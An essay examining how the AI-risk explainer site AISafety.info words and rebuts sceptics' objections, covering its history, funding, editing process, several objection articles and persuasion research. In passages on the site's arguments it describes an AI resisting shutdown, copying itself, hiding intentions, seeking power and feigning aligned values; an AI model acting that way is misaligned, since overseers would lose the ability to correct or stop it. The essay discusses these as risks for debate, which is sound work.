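# How AISafety.info states and answers objections to AI risk

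## What AISafety.info is and how its articles are made

AISafety.info, also known as Stampy, is a question-and-answer website about the risk that artificial intelligence will cause human extinction. Rob Miles, who makes YouTube videos about AI safety, founded the site, and volunteers and paid editors write it. Many of its articles explain a concept or summarise research. Others are objection articles, which have a sceptic's objection as the title, usually put as a question, and answer it in the text.

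Answering an objection requires stating it first, which can be done well or badly. A straw man is a weak or distorted version of a view, while a steelman is the strongest version of a view one disagrees with. Take the objection that people could just switch a dangerous AI off. A straw man of it is the belief that a machine cleverer than any human would do nothing while somebody went to unplug it. A steelman might be that companies own the data centres and can cut the power and the network, and that an AI becoming dangerous would probably misbehave clumsily first, while it was still easy to stop. Someone could reject both versions, but only an answer to the steelman would tell a thoughtful sceptic anything new.

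### The claim that the site defends

AISafety.info is about existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic damage to humanity's future. *What is this site about?*, in a copy from June 2026, says the site concentrates on the extinction-scale dangers that could arise if future AI systems able to outsmart humans acted in ways their designers and users did not intend. An AI system that pursues goals nobody meant it to have is usually called "misaligned". A terrorist who gets a chatbot to help with a pathogen falls outside this main subject, as does a biased hiring program.

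AISafety.info's *A case for AI safety* (copy from April 2025) starts with the companies trying to build AI that can match or beat people at nearly every kind of mental work. Such an AI could also do AI research, so it might soon lead to AI far beyond human ability. Developers train these systems by adjusting billions of numbers until the behaviour looks right, rather than writing them line by line. The team argues that nobody understands how the numbers produce the behaviour, so a system may learn a different goal from the one its makers intended. The article's example is an AI that researchers trained to get a high score in the boat-racing game Coast Runners. Its boat looped around collecting power-ups and didn't complete the course.

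The worry is that a slightly wrong goal, harmless in a boat that goes round in circles, could be dangerous in a much more capable system. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and with nobody able to interfere, so a superintelligent AI whose only aim was to keep someone supplied with coffee would have reason to acquire farmland, run its own deliveries and stop people from shutting it down. It could then cause human extinction by getting rid of people who might oppose it, or as a side effect of taking over the land and resources that humans live on, much as humans have done to other species.

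A sceptic can reject any step of this argument. *A case for AI safety* summarises sceptics' views in one sentence, which says that some expect human-level AI to be many decades away and others expect to control it like any other technology. It then states that it is no longer reasonable to treat extinction risk as a fringe concern. Any fuller account of sceptics' views on the site has to come from the objection articles.

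### From a Discord server to 300 articles

The project began among volunteers on Miles's Discord server. An early call for helpers, *Student project for engaging with AI alignment*, describes a prototype FAQ and a wiki that held its questions and answers. Four students from an effective altruism group in Norway had already tried the work for three hours a week over six weeks.

Paid work for writers began in early 2023, when AISafety.info's *AI Safety Info Distillation Fellowship* offered up to five people $2,500 a month for three months of full-time editing. ("Distillation" means condensing research into short summaries with links.) A team member wrote that they had by then been building towards the platform for three years. A second fellowship at the same pay followed from July to October 2023. AISafety.info planned to choose those fellows mainly by the articles they wrote and the help they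 gave other writers at a three-day event in June, which had a top prize of $1,000.

On 5 October 2023 the team announced the site on two web forums, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum. The team's post, *Stampy's AI Safety Info soft launch*, reported 280 live answers and hundreds more in draft. The team planned a full launch through Miles's YouTube channel once it felt confident in the answers.

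*Creating an interactive FAQ to explain existential risk from AI*, AISafety.info's 2023 funding application, reports about $46,000 from a donor organisation called Saving Humanity from Homo Sapiens and $54,000 from the Long-Term Future Fund, both for the fellowships, plus an offer of $75,000 from Lightspeed Grants for another fellowship. At $7,500 a fellow, the first two grants would pay about thirteen people for one term each. Steven Kaas, who led the fellows, said the site had 15,000 unique visitors in 30 days, but he didn't think the figure indicated much about the longer term. The Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2023 to March 2024* grant report also records $99,330 for Alignment Ecosystem Development, a nonprofit that has built, maintained or partnered with about fifteen projects. AISafety.info is one of them, so it can have received only part of that grant.

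Those figures all come from the site's early years, but the collection seems to have stayed roughly the size it was at the soft launch. AISafety.info's *What are some other introductions to AI safety*, which is undated but lists a 2025 report, mentions "300+ other articles" on the site. That number is rounded and doesn't show how much the editors have rewritten.

AISafety.info was still being worked on in the spring of 2026. *Your personalised AI Safety research feed*, an aggregator page, lists a new AISafety.info article from 26 February on representation theorems, a topic in decision theory. The copy of the front page in Longterm Wiki's *AISafety.info*, from 20 March, has a reader survey and links for people who want to donate, write code or write articles. It gives the project's legal home as Ashgro Inc, an American public charity. In April, *Volunteer projects*, a list on the partner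 site AISafety.com, listed the project as active and looking for people to suggest changes to its articles.

The project's finances look much worse. In *Keep Stampy Alive*, an undated appeal on AISafety.info, the team writes that "Stampy is about to die." The project usually spends about $12,000 a month, but had cut that to $6,000 by running with a skeleton crew. The team asked for $40,000, which it expected to last three to four months. The copy from May 2026 shows $395 raised, enough to pay for about two days at the lower rate. Larger gifts may have come by other routes. But a skeleton crew will have trouble keeping 300 articles current on a subject that changes as fast as AI, and a sceptic may well find an answer written for an earlier generation of systems.

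### How an article comes about

In the early years, the team collected questions through threads on the Effective Altruism Forum, where people could ask anything about AI safety, however basic, on the understanding that the site might use what they wrote. Some commenters had real disagreements. One asked why researchers assume that aligning an AI with a single person is most of the work of aligning it with everybody, and remained unconvinced after several replies, including one from Miles. According to AISafety.info's first fellowship announcement, readers could also request an answer when their search of the site found none. Writers could propose questions too.

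AISafety.info's guide for participants in the June 2023 event describes the next steps. A writer picks a question from a short list of suggestions or from the full list, where each entry has a status such as "Not started" or "Bulletpoint sketch". Each question has its own Google document. The writer leaves the document alone if another participant has claimed it, but if it holds only an old draft, the writer can move that below a line marked "Scratchpad" and start again. Answers are usually a few paragraphs long, with links to outside sources. Writers may use a language model for the first draft if they mark it as such, know the subject well enough to spot invented facts, and take responsibility for any they miss.

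Articles at the event usually had one main author, who had the final say while others commented and suggested changes. The author could open a discussion thread on Discord and tag the @feedback group to ask for comments. After getting a lot of feedback and feeling highly confident in the text, the author would tag @reviewer. This was the normal route to publication, although few articles were meant to get that far during the event, and the editors could still change a text before it was published. Miles was the quality control manager, according to AISafety.info's funding application.

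Articles stay open to comments after publication. At the soft launch, an edit button in the corner of every answer led to the Google document behind it, where readers could leave comments and suggestions, which the team promised to work through. The document for *What is this site about?*, a typical example, starts with the article text, followed by a space for other ways of phrasing the question, a space for related questions, and a scratchpad, where an editor has noted a plan for another article on who writes and funds the site.

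So a sceptic who thinks an article misstates his view can object in the margin of the working draft, but he has to come to it himself. The 2023 guide has no step where writers show an objection article to someone who holds the objection. The @feedback and @reviewer tags reach people on Miles's Discord server, and the soft launch's call for outside comment went to two forums where worry about AI risk is common. The guide refers writers to separate style guidelines for "what text to write", which is where one would expect to find any rule about stating objections fairly.

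### Questions that open into more questions

In its fellowship announcement, AISafety.info wrote that lists of frequently asked questions tend to be either too long for readers to find their question or too short to answer it. The team addressed this with an expanding page that starts with a few example questions. When a reader clicks on one, the answer opens in place and related questions appear, which can be clicked to bring up more. A collection of several hundred articles therefore looks like a short list. Readers who already know what they want to ask can use a search that matches meaning as well as exact words.

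Editors choose the follow-up questions by hand and list them under the "Related" heading in each document. This could suit objections well, because the answer to one objection often raises another. Someone who reads that a superintelligent AI would resist being shut down may want to know why it would care, and an editor can put that question directly below the answer.

In the comments on AISafety.info's soft-launch post, one reader complained that closing a question left all its sub-questions open, which filled up the page, and that nothing showed which question had led to which. The team agreed that this was confusing and had been planning to change it. Another reader, who was no expert in AI, went through the opening section as a complete beginner might and asked what "increasingly capable" AI systems were capable of. The reply conceded that an answer for all audiences has to balance gaps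 in the reasoning against length and breadth.

It also works only if people keep clicking. A team member who watched recordings of visits from June to August 2024, all involving the site's chatbot, wrote in AISafety.info's *Stampy chatbot usage recordings* that many were "fleetingly brief". Some visitors chose a suggested question and seemed to read the answer, but fewer went on to another. Visitors to the expanding page may have behaved differently, but if they didn't, most of them saw no more than one round of objection and reply, which makes it especially important for each article to state the objection properly the first time.

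The front page also presents the case for AI risk first and has no obvious place for objections, so doubtful visitors have to look for them. *Rebutting Skeptical Arguments About AI Existential Risks*, by PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a pause in AI development, refers readers to an AISafety.info page titled "Objections and responses". Longterm Wiki's copy of the March 2026 front page has no similar heading. The page opens with the claim that smarter-than-human AI may come soon and could lead to extinction. Below that are a button labelled "I need more arguments" and links to four supporting claims, including that experts are highly concerned.

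### What the team promises its readers

On AISafety.info's page about itself, the team says it aims to inform people about the risk of extinction "rather than to advocate for any particular policy". It intends the content to reflect the views of AI safety researchers in general. The team admits that these researchers often disagree substantially, and in those cases it tries to represent all of the major positions.

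This promise applies to disagreement inside the field, so safety researchers who differ over whether present training methods could yield a safe superintelligence can expect to find their views on the site. The page doesn't mention sceptics outside the field, such as a computer scientist who thinks the whole worry rests on a confusion. The page, the soft-launch post and the funding application contain no commitment to steelman such sceptics.

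The donation page for AISafety.info lists people "seeking answers to their objections" among the site's intended readers. This commits the team to answering sceptics, but it leaves open whether sceptics would recognise their own views in the questions the site answers.

The pledge about policy also leaves plenty of room for persuasion. AISafety.info's *Intro to AI safety* says at the start that it will "explain and build a case for" existential risk from AI. This is consistent with the pledge, since one can argue that a danger is real without having a view on which law to pass. AISafety.info's longer case comes closer to taking a position on policy when it ends with the hope of building "the collective will to demand better safeguards".

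In the 2023 application, AISafety.info warned that views common in the AI safety community might be mistaken or badly conceptualised, and that people might make bad decisions because of them. It also feared that the site might convince readers that AI is very powerful without convincing them that alignment is hard. This second fear shows that the people who word the objections want readers to accept the answers. Their account of the other side can still be fair, and AISafety.info's list of other introductions does point readers to a separate document of arguments that AI safety might be less important.

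## How the articles state and answer objections, and how to test their fairness

A typical objection article states the sceptic's view in the title and perhaps a paragraph, and the editors' reply takes up the rest. That is reasonable on a site that exists to answer questions, but it makes the article's fairness depend heavily on the wording of the title and on what the editors assume in their reply.

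### Is AI just a tool?

In a copy from October 2024, the full title of AISafety.info's *Isn't AI just a tool like any other?* continues with a question about whether AI will "just do what we tell it to". The editors first agree that a program always does what its programmers programmed it to do. This doesn't weaken their argument, because developers train modern AI instead of writing out its behaviour, and the editors argue that training makes it hard to ensure that the model does what anyone wanted.

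They then say that AI differs from a calculator in two ways. AI models are black boxes, so nobody can see why they do what they do, and they are goal-oriented, so they look for ways to reach an objective. The user of an ordinary tool decides how to reach the objective and can change course at any moment. An AI that decides this for itself may satisfy the instruction in a way that causes damage nobody thought to forbid. It may also find that gaining power, deceiving people or blocking the off switch would help. The editors allow that someone might build an AI that leaves every choice to humans, but they expect AI to become more independent because that would make it more useful.

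The ending is out of date. The editors predict that tools will become more like agents and add that some AI companies have declared the goal of building agents. AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, are now ordinary products, so the editors could describe them instead of predicting them. The warning that an AI will optimise its "literal instructions" is also dated, because it applies better to a game-playing program that maximises a score than to a language model, which usually interprets instructions as the user meant them.

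The April 2025 copy of AISafety.info's *AI may pursue goals* is better on this. The editors name OpenAI's Operator, which clicks and types in a web browser, and a similar feature of Anthropic's chatbot Claude. They also explain that someone can turn a tool that plans well into an agent by telling it to keep thinking of actions that would make some goal more likely and letting it carry them out.

A sceptic can agree that agents exist and still think they do as they're told. A documented case from 2026 in which an agent on a routine job got round a restriction it could have respected would help more, if it included a record of what the user had asked for. A rate per thousand tasks would be better still, since a sceptic could reply to a single case that every tool breaks sometimes.

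The article's title is also a problem because it combines the view that AI is a tool with the belief that it will just do what we tell it to. The Oxford Internet Institute's *AI is not an agent, AI is a tool* takes the first view but warns about becoming dependent on AI systems and the logic built into them, which may erode people's autonomy and privacy. Someone who thinks this way is hardly confident that AI will just obey. More naive sceptics no doubt are, but answering them does little to answer sceptics with these concerns.

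### Isn't the real concern something else?

AISafety.info's *Isn't the real concern that people will misuse AI?* has companion articles about deepfakes, unemployment, surveillance and bias. The articles grant that each harm is real, often with good examples, and all except the one on deepfakes then turn to the risk the site is about.

This works well for misuse. The editors compare AI with fire, which people can use to burn down a village but which can also burn down a city by accident. AI would therefore need to be safe even if nobody used it maliciously. A sceptic can accept all of this and dispute only how likely a catastrophic accident is.

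The answer about unemployment is weaker. The editors note that machines took the jobs of weavers and bank tellers, and they accept that AI may replace workers much faster than new jobs appear. They add that later, "assuming humanity is not wiped out", there might be so much wealth that nobody needs to work. They say they focus on extinction because a superintelligence able to outcompete many of us for jobs might also be able to kill us all.

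But most people who call unemployment the real concern presumably don't expect a superintelligence that could kill everyone, or they would worry about that instead. The editors' reason for ranking extinction higher is the claim in dispute, and they offer nothing here to support it.

Getting from AI taking people's jobs to AI killing people requires a separate argument. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022), a list of gaps in the usual argument for AI risk, notes that AI systems will probably not receive wages. Their owners will sell the work and keep the money, so an AI could replace every accountant in the country without earning any money itself. The editors also don't discuss who would own the new wealth, which is what many people who fear automation are worried about.

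In the fuller version of the surveillance answer, the editors mention that AI might make dissent virtually impossible and lead to a stable worldwide totalitarian state, which would count as an existential risk even if humanity survived. They conclude only that preventing such misuse is not enough, because well-meaning developers could still cause a catastrophe. This is true, but it gives no reason to rank misalignment above surveillance.

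On bias, the articles quote the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who asks whether we should ignore future sea level rise because climate change is already causing droughts. His question is a fair argument against choosing only one problem. The team says it focuses on extinction because it perceives the dangers of superintelligence as imminent and of the greatest importance. This explanation is candid, but it doesn't help readers who perceive those dangers differently.

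People who refer to "the real concern" often mean that talk of extinction itself does harm by drawing attention away from present problems. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, complains that safety worries "completely hijacked" public discussion of AI that September, and that the language of superintelligence misdirects public concern.

In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) turn this complaint into a formal argument. Its first premise is that talk of existential risk has four effects: more hype and investment, tech executives dominating the policy debate, companies steering discussion towards the future, and politicians writing laws for future AI. The second is that these effects would distract from present harms.

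Swoboda and colleagues ask whether each effect exists, whether talk of extinction causes it, and whether it would distract anyone. They find little support for these claims. Investment in generative AI rose nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation than talk of extinction. California's governor signed several bills on current problems such as deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk.

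This is much fuller than the site's answers, and it doesn't require the reader to believe in superintelligence. But Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which coordinated the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in large AI experiments, so one side of the dispute helped write the other side's premises. Sinha, who counts at least one such wave of alarm a year since that letter, might not need any premise about investment.

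Swoboda and colleagues also reconstruct a stronger version of the misuse objection. It holds that any AI catastrophe would require some human failing, such as carelessness or malice, and that we already have good reason to reduce those failings, so there is little need to study AI takeover separately. They answer that the advice to reduce human failings is empty if every mistake counts as one, and that if only some mistakes count, we may need to study takeover to learn which ones matter. AISafety.info could use this reply unchanged.

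### The Pascal's mugging article

Pascal's wager is the argument that people should believe in God, however unlikely his existence, because the reward for believing is infinite if he exists. Pascal's mugging is a finite version. A stranger asks for your wallet and promises an enormous reward. You don't believe him, so he raises the offer. A promise 10^100 times as large is harder to believe, but not 10^100 times harder, so anyone who decides by multiplying the reward by its probability will eventually hand over the wallet.

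AISafety.info's *Aren't AI existential risk concerns just an example of Pascal's mugging?*, in a copy from March 2026, states the objection clearly and fairly. The risks are unproven and somewhat speculative, while the stakes include eight billion lives and whatever future people might have done with the resources of whole galaxies. Worrying about AI can therefore look like Pascal's mugging, in which huge stakes are used to justify acting on a tiny probability. The article replies that the usual arguments don't require anyone to overlook a tiny probability, because they make disaster "actually quite plausible, and maybe even probable". A footnote adds that a sceptic may have a good reason to think catastrophe extremely improbable, and that critics should then discuss that reason instead of Pascal's mugging.

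The footnote is good advice, but the main reply is about the wrong probability. An offer is a mugging when there is only a minuscule chance that paying will change the outcome, even if the disaster itself is likely. Suppose a hurricane has an even chance of flooding your town, and a stranger offers to turn it back by chanting if you give him your wallet. You would be foolish to pay, because he almost certainly can't do anything about the hurricane. The risk of disaster only sets an upper limit on the chance that paying will help, since nobody can lower a 10% risk by more than ten percentage points.

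Some invented numbers show the difference. If one person's career in AI safety lowers the risk of extinction by one in a million, it saves 8,000 of the 8 billion people alive in expectation, whether the risk started at 5% or 50%. But there is a 999,999 in a million chance that the career makes no difference to humanity's survival. Someone who distrusts tiny chances of huge benefits may well balk at those odds, and hearing that disaster is plausible won't reassure them.

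The site's answer is enough when the question is what society should do. Most people accept that governments and companies acting together could greatly reduce the risk, if it is real, so the site can rebut the comparison with Pascal's mugging by showing that the risk is high. An individual deciding what to do with their own life also needs a premise about their own influence.

Small individual contributions can add up. If 10,000 people each lower the risk by one in a million, together they lower it by one percentage point, which saves 80 million lives in expectation. If each of them decides not to help because his own share is negligible, none of that reduction happens. Pascal's mugging doesn't work this way, because if 10,000 people hand their wallets to the same stranger, he is no more likely to be telling the truth. Real careers probably fall in between, since some people will duplicate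 each other's work and a few may make things worse.

One in a million may also be too low an estimate for someone who could meet a minister or the head of an AI company. People vote, or campaign against nuclear war, even though they are unlikely to change the outcome, and nobody accuses them of falling for Pascal's mugging, although an hour spent voting is a much smaller commitment than a forty-year career.

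Some sceptics use the comparison to make a different objection, that laws shouldn't be based on a probability with no track record behind it, whether it is large or small. Replying that the risk is really 10% doesn't answer this objection, because they would distrust that estimate too.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a related point in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They call catastrophic misalignment "speculative", meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research may be able to show whether it is. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers gave about a 2% chance, early that year, of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was either going to hit or not, and further measurements settled the matter.

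AISafety.info's footnote doesn't address this sceptic's position. In it, the editors invite critics to give a reason for thinking catastrophe extremely improbable, but he doesn't claim to have one. He thinks the people who call it plausible should give a reason. The editors say only that we shouldn't be very surprised if a technology smarter than us, which we aren't sure how to control, wiped us out, and this describes AI in terms he disputes. The article would be better if they added that governments have to decide something in the meantime, and that waiting for better estimates means betting that the risk is low.

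### Three questions to ask of an answer

Readers can check an objection article for fairness by asking whether someone who holds the objection would accept the wording, whether the editors answer the strongest known version, and whether they assume their conclusion.

The ideological Turing test is a strict check on how an objection is worded. It is named after Alan Turing's test, in which a judge tries to tell a computer from a person by their written answers. In the ideological version, an editor who worries about AI writes a paragraph defending, for example, the tool view, and several people who hold that view do the same. Other people who hold it then try to pick out the editor's paragraph, and the editor passes if they do no better than guessing.

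AISafety.info often states an objection in a single line, which is too short to reveal whether the writer believes it, so its editors would first have to write more. Interviews with skeptics would be a good place to start. Trötzmüller (2022), in *Why EAs are skeptical about AI Safety*, interviewed 22 effective altruists who doubted the risk or thought their movement overrated it, and set out their arguments. Without such interviews, editors could easily misstate a view they don't share. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, warn that it is hard to understand one worldview while committed to another. They suspect that even some of their new supporters, won over by disappointment with OpenAI's GPT-5, have misunderstood them.

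The off-switch objection shows why it matters to answer the strongest version of an objection. The notes to AISafety.info's *Why can't we just turn the AI off* list ways an AI could avoid shutdown, such as copying itself over the internet or hiding its intentions. The editors also concede that some modern language models may already be "corrigible", meaning that they let people correct them or switch them off. But Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct a stronger objection, in which the off switch is only the last of several checkpoints. Long before anyone needs it, people decide whether to build a superintelligence at all, whether to automate the whole economy and whether to give an AI access to weapons. An answer about the switch alone would not address those earlier decisions.

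A reader can find hidden assumptions by crossing out every sentence the sceptic would reject and seeing what is left. Most of the misuse answer remains, because nobody denies that accidents happen without malice. The unemployment answer loses its main reason. Premises the sceptic has granted can stay. Swoboda and colleagues may therefore fairly argue that a superintelligence would outwit people at the later checkpoints, because the objection they are answering accepts for the sake of argument that superintelligence is possible.

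The main argument against steelmanning is that the strongest version of a sceptic's argument may differ from the wording he would accept. People improve an opponent's argument by their own standards, and can end up with one he never held. For example, an editor might hear the word "Pascalian", then construct and refute a careful argument about the effect of a single career, when the sceptic only wanted to know where the 10% came from. Swoboda and colleagues openly accept this risk, writing that they are "less concerned with exegetic accuracy" and attributing their premises to nobody in particular.

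Still, a reader who wants to know whether AI is dangerous needs the best objection, even if no living sceptic holds it. To meet that need and also represent sceptics accurately, the editors could first quote and answer a sceptic's objection, then present any improved version as their own.

### Objections that the site needs to cover

If the articles answered only easy objections, they would give a lopsided picture even if each answer were fair. Grace's list of sixteen counterarguments is a good check on coverage, partly because she is not hostile to the case for AI risk. She concludes that existential risk from AI is a reasonable concern, though she doesn't see how anyone could think it overwhelmingly likely. She divides the usual argument into three steps: superhuman AI will probably have goals, those goals will probably be bad for us, and AI with bad goals will probably take control. With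 each counterargument, she describes how the world might look if it were right.

Several of Grace's arguments bear on AISafety.info's answers. The editors expect tools to turn into agents because agents are more useful. Grace points out that having a goal is a matter of degree, from a thermostat to a system that would build a mining empire to keep your room at 68 degrees. An AI between these might make Walmart more profitable without looking for strange new ways to do it. If AIs that pursue goals to extremes tend to cause damage, customers have a reason to buy more moderate ones.

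She also doubts that small errors in an AI's values would be fatal. AI trained on many faces almost never draws one without a nose, and she thinks AI might learn human values about as well. She makes an exception for an AI that pretends to share our values until it is free, because its real goals could be almost anything.

Grace's final counterargument applies the argument for AI risk to corporations instead of AI. Corporations pursue goals that differ from ours and can do things that no individual can, yet we don't expect them to exterminate us. AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent* says they are superintelligent only in a limited sense, which is one difference that might make the comparison fail. Grace demands that the original argument include such differences, so that it applies to AI and not to corporations. *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, by the research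 group AI Impacts, simply lists counterarguments like this one under each argument, without a rebuttal.

Ordinary people may hold different objections. *Taxonomy of AI-risk counterarguments* cites a British poll in which 61% of those who put the risk below 1% gave as a reason that civilisation would be destroyed before AI got that far. Only about a third thought AI wouldn't be able to defeat humanity, and about as many thought it wouldn't want to.

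AISafety.info seems to have no article on Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology*, which probably sets out the best-developed sceptical position. They compare AI with electricity, which took nearly 40 years to show up in productivity figures because factory owners had to redesign their buildings and work around it. They expect AI to spread slowly too, above all where mistakes are dangerous, because models that people can't understand are hard to test. AISafety.info's editors treat this opacity as a danger, but on Narayanan and Kapoor's view it also slows adoption.

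Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI's capabilities may grow indefinitely, but they think people can limit its power through audits, monitoring, automatic cut-outs and restricted access. They discuss the same boat-racing program as AISafety.info's longer case for AI safety, and conclude that agents designed that way would be "more ineffective than they will be dangerous" in the real world. In their example, a robot that stole paperclips to fetch them quickly would never get a more important job.

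An AI that behaves well until it is given a high-stakes job is the hard case for them. They acknowledge that leading models have already shown some deception, and call it an engineering problem that developers can work on with AI's help. Their central disagreement with AISafety.info is over whether tests at low stakes reveal how an AI will act at high stakes. That would be a better subject for an article than whether AI is a tool.

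Any such article would have to address the current version of the position. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) defends the framework "unless and until" there is some discontinuity, such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates the research that improves AI. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, a restatement from November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they still think human and organisational change will determine how quickly it has effects. They want society to become more resilient, with alignment as only one defence among many.

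*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply written outside AISafety.info, concedes that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about the labour market in 2035. Its author thinks the more important question is whether AI might change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology did.

AISafety.info could argue more narrowly that an AI doing research inside the company that built it might become dangerous before it had spread anywhere. The obstacles that Narayanan and Kapoor describe mostly slow AI that hospitals, factories and other organisations have to adopt, so an AI used internally faces far fewer of them. Kapoor and colleagues plan to test regularly whether agents can do open-ended AI research. In their first results, expert reviewers rejected the papers by leading agents. If later agents pass, the strongest sceptical position will lose one of its supports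 by its proponents' own standard.

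## Whether answering objections changes readers' minds

Nobody seems to have run a controlled test of whether AISafety.info's articles change minds, comparing the views of people who read an article with those of similar people who read something else. The nearest evidence comes from tests of other persuasive texts, including a climate website built in much the same way.

### Mentioning an objection and refuting it

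A two-sided message is a persuasive text that mentions opposing arguments. It is refutational if it also answers them, as an objection article does. *Persuasive Success And Normatively-Desirable Argumentative Conduct* (2002) reports a 1999 meta-analysis by the communication researcher Daniel O'Keefe, which pooled the results of many experiments. Across 42 studies, refutational messages were more persuasive than one-sided ones (average correlation 0.08). Across 65 studies, messages that mentioned objections without answering them were less persuasive than one-sided ones (average correlation −0.05).

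These effects are small and unreliable. If 46 in 100 readers agreed with a one-sided text, a correlation of 0.08 would mean that about 54 in 100 agreed with one that also answered objections. *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness* (O'Keefe and Hoeken, 2021) pooled 107 comparisons of one-sided and two-sided messages, with 20,111 participants, and found no average difference, presumably because the effects of the two kinds of two-sided message cancelled out. It estimated that the correlation in a new study could plausibly fall between −0.28 and 0.27. Limiting the comparisons to particular messages or audiences rarely made the results of any design choice much more predictable.

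A small poll about AI risk fits the finding that unanswered objections backfire. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes four rounds of a survey in which Americans estimated the chance that advanced AI would lead to extinction or something similarly bad, read one argument for worrying, and estimated again. The arguments came from *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*. In the first round, each argument was followed by its counterarguments, with no reply, and 21 people lowered their estimates, seven raised them and 12 kept them the same. In the main round, with 500 people and no counterarguments, 20% raised their estimates and 15% lowered them, and the average rose by about 1.3 percentage points.

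AI Impacts called the survey "small and scrappy", and the rounds differed in other ways too. One group rated a control argument, that AI might contribute a lot to music production, as more compelling than most of the real arguments. A commenter suggested following each counterargument with a response, as AISafety.info's articles do, but the survey didn't include that version.

### Weakened objections and strong ones

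Research on inoculation is less suitable as a guide for a site that wants to be fair, because inoculation first shows people a weakened counterargument together with its refutation, so that they can resist the full-strength version later. In an early experiment, McGuire (1961) compared defences of about 600 words that either supported a belief or refuted arguments against it. A more recent meta-analysis, *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation*, found that inoculation lowered the credibility of misinformation by 0.36 standard deviations and raised that of real information by 0.20.

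An editor who only wanted to make readers resistant might therefore prefer a weak version of each objection. Research on debunking seems to support this choice. *Debunking*, a meta-analysis covering 6,878 people, found that corrections worked less well when the audience had come up with reasons to believe the false claim. For this reason, the Association for Psychological Science's *Counterarguments Are Critical to Debunking Misinformation* advises news outlets against dwelling on detailed arguments for a myth.

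That advice would rule out much steelmanning, but it assumes that the writer knows the claim is false. The objection that society will adapt to AI in time is a forecast that well-informed people share. Inoculation is also meant for people who don't yet hold the belief, whereas a sceptic who looks up his own objection already holds it, probably in a stronger form than an inoculation would present. Refuting a weaker argument is unlikely to change his mind. None of these studies compared a weak and a strong statement of the same objection to AI risk, each with its best answer, so whether steelmanning does any harm, and how much, is unknown.

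In debunking research, corrections worked better when people developed their own explanation of why the claim was wrong. AISafety.info could apply this by first asking readers what an AI would have to do to survive someone pulling the plug, and then listing the possibilities.

### A climate site's test of its own rebuttals

The website Skeptical Science, founded by John Cook in 2007 and maintained by academics and volunteers, has more than 250 pages that each rebut a myth about climate change. Cook, Winkler and colleagues tested the rebuttals on people who had reached one through Google (*Quantifying the impact of Skeptical Science rebuttals in reducing climate misperceptions*, 2026). They asked each visitor to rate one statement, either a fact or a myth, on a six-point scale, and to rate it again after scrolling to the end of the page. Between November 2021 and July 2025, 13,432 people gave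 the first rating and 6,261 gave both.

Agreement with the myths fell, as the team had hoped, but so did agreement with the facts. Both changes were small, and overall accuracy didn't improve significantly. Of the visitors who started on the wrong side of the scale, 7.2% ended on the right side. The median visitor spent about a minute on the page, including answering the first question.

Cook and colleagues had no control group, so they can't tell how many people would have changed their answers anyway. This matters most for their finding that the least accurate visitors improved most. People who start at the bottom of a scale can't score any lower, and some will have picked an extreme answer carelessly. The study also leaves out everyone who gave up before the end of a page, and those people may have been the least convinced.

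The fall in belief in the facts is the worrying result for AISafety.info, because a reader who sees a claim and its rebuttal together may end up doubting both. The team compared its three best and three worst pages and found that only the best clearly explained a fact that could replace the myth. One of the worst answered the myth "it's cooling" with little more than "it's warming". AISafety.info's article on the objection that AI is just a tool avoids this mistake by explaining how a trained system comes to pursue a goal, rather than only denying the objection.

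Nearly half of the visitors to Skeptical Science already held the most accurate view. They may have wanted material for arguments with other people, though the researchers didn't ask. If AISafety.info's readers are similar, many people who read an objection article don't hold the objection, and the article may mainly affect what they later tell a friend who does.

### Titles that state the objection

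An objection article puts the sceptic's view in its most prominent place. Skeptical Science used to do the same, but later redesigned its pages to play down the myth and lead with the fact. Experiments with news articles give some reason for the redesign. In those experiments, headlines that stressed a secondary point affected what readers remembered and inferred, apparently because people struggle to revise a first impression.

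AISafety.info's titles are usually questions rather than statements. One of them, "Isn't AI just a tool?", is a leading question that favours the sceptic's answer. In the 18 studies of rhetorical questions that O'Keefe and Hoeken reviewed, questions were very slightly more persuasive than statements, with a correlation of 0.06. If that also holds for titles, the phrasing would make the objection more persuasive, but only by a tiny amount, and a clear answer in the first line of the text might cancel the effect.

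The larger problem is that some people see the title and never open the answer. The site's expanding page lists questions, and a visitor who skims past several objections has in effect read a two-sided message without the refutations, which O'Keefe found to be less persuasive than a message that leaves the objections out. A title such as "Why an AI might not stay a tool" would avoid this. But it would be harder to find for sceptics who type their objection into a search engine, and it would tell them the verdict before they read the answer. A neutral question, such as "Is AI just a tool?", might be the best compromise.

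### What "conversion" measures

Campaigners have reported that articles and videos about AI risk convert 30% to 65% of their audience, which is hard to reconcile with the small effects above. The figures come from research by Alexia Georgiadis at the Existential Risk Observatory, described in Otto (2023), *Paper Summary*. Ten groups of 50 American or Dutch adults each saw one news article or video. Before and after, participants ranked the events they thought most likely to cause human extinction within a century. The Observatory later described the list as having three places. A participant counted as converted if AI newly appeared in their list or moved up it. The conversion rate ranged from 26% to 64% and averaged 40%.

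Suppose somebody lists nuclear war, a pandemic and climate change as possible causes of extinction, watches a video about AI killing everyone, and then replaces climate change with AI on a second list. That person counts as converted under this measure, but may still believe that engineers would switch off any dangerous AI and that the chance of extinction is one in a million. The measure shows that AI has come to mind as a possible cause of extinction, which is to be expected a few minutes after a video on the subject. It includes no question about any objection, so it can't show that one has been answered.

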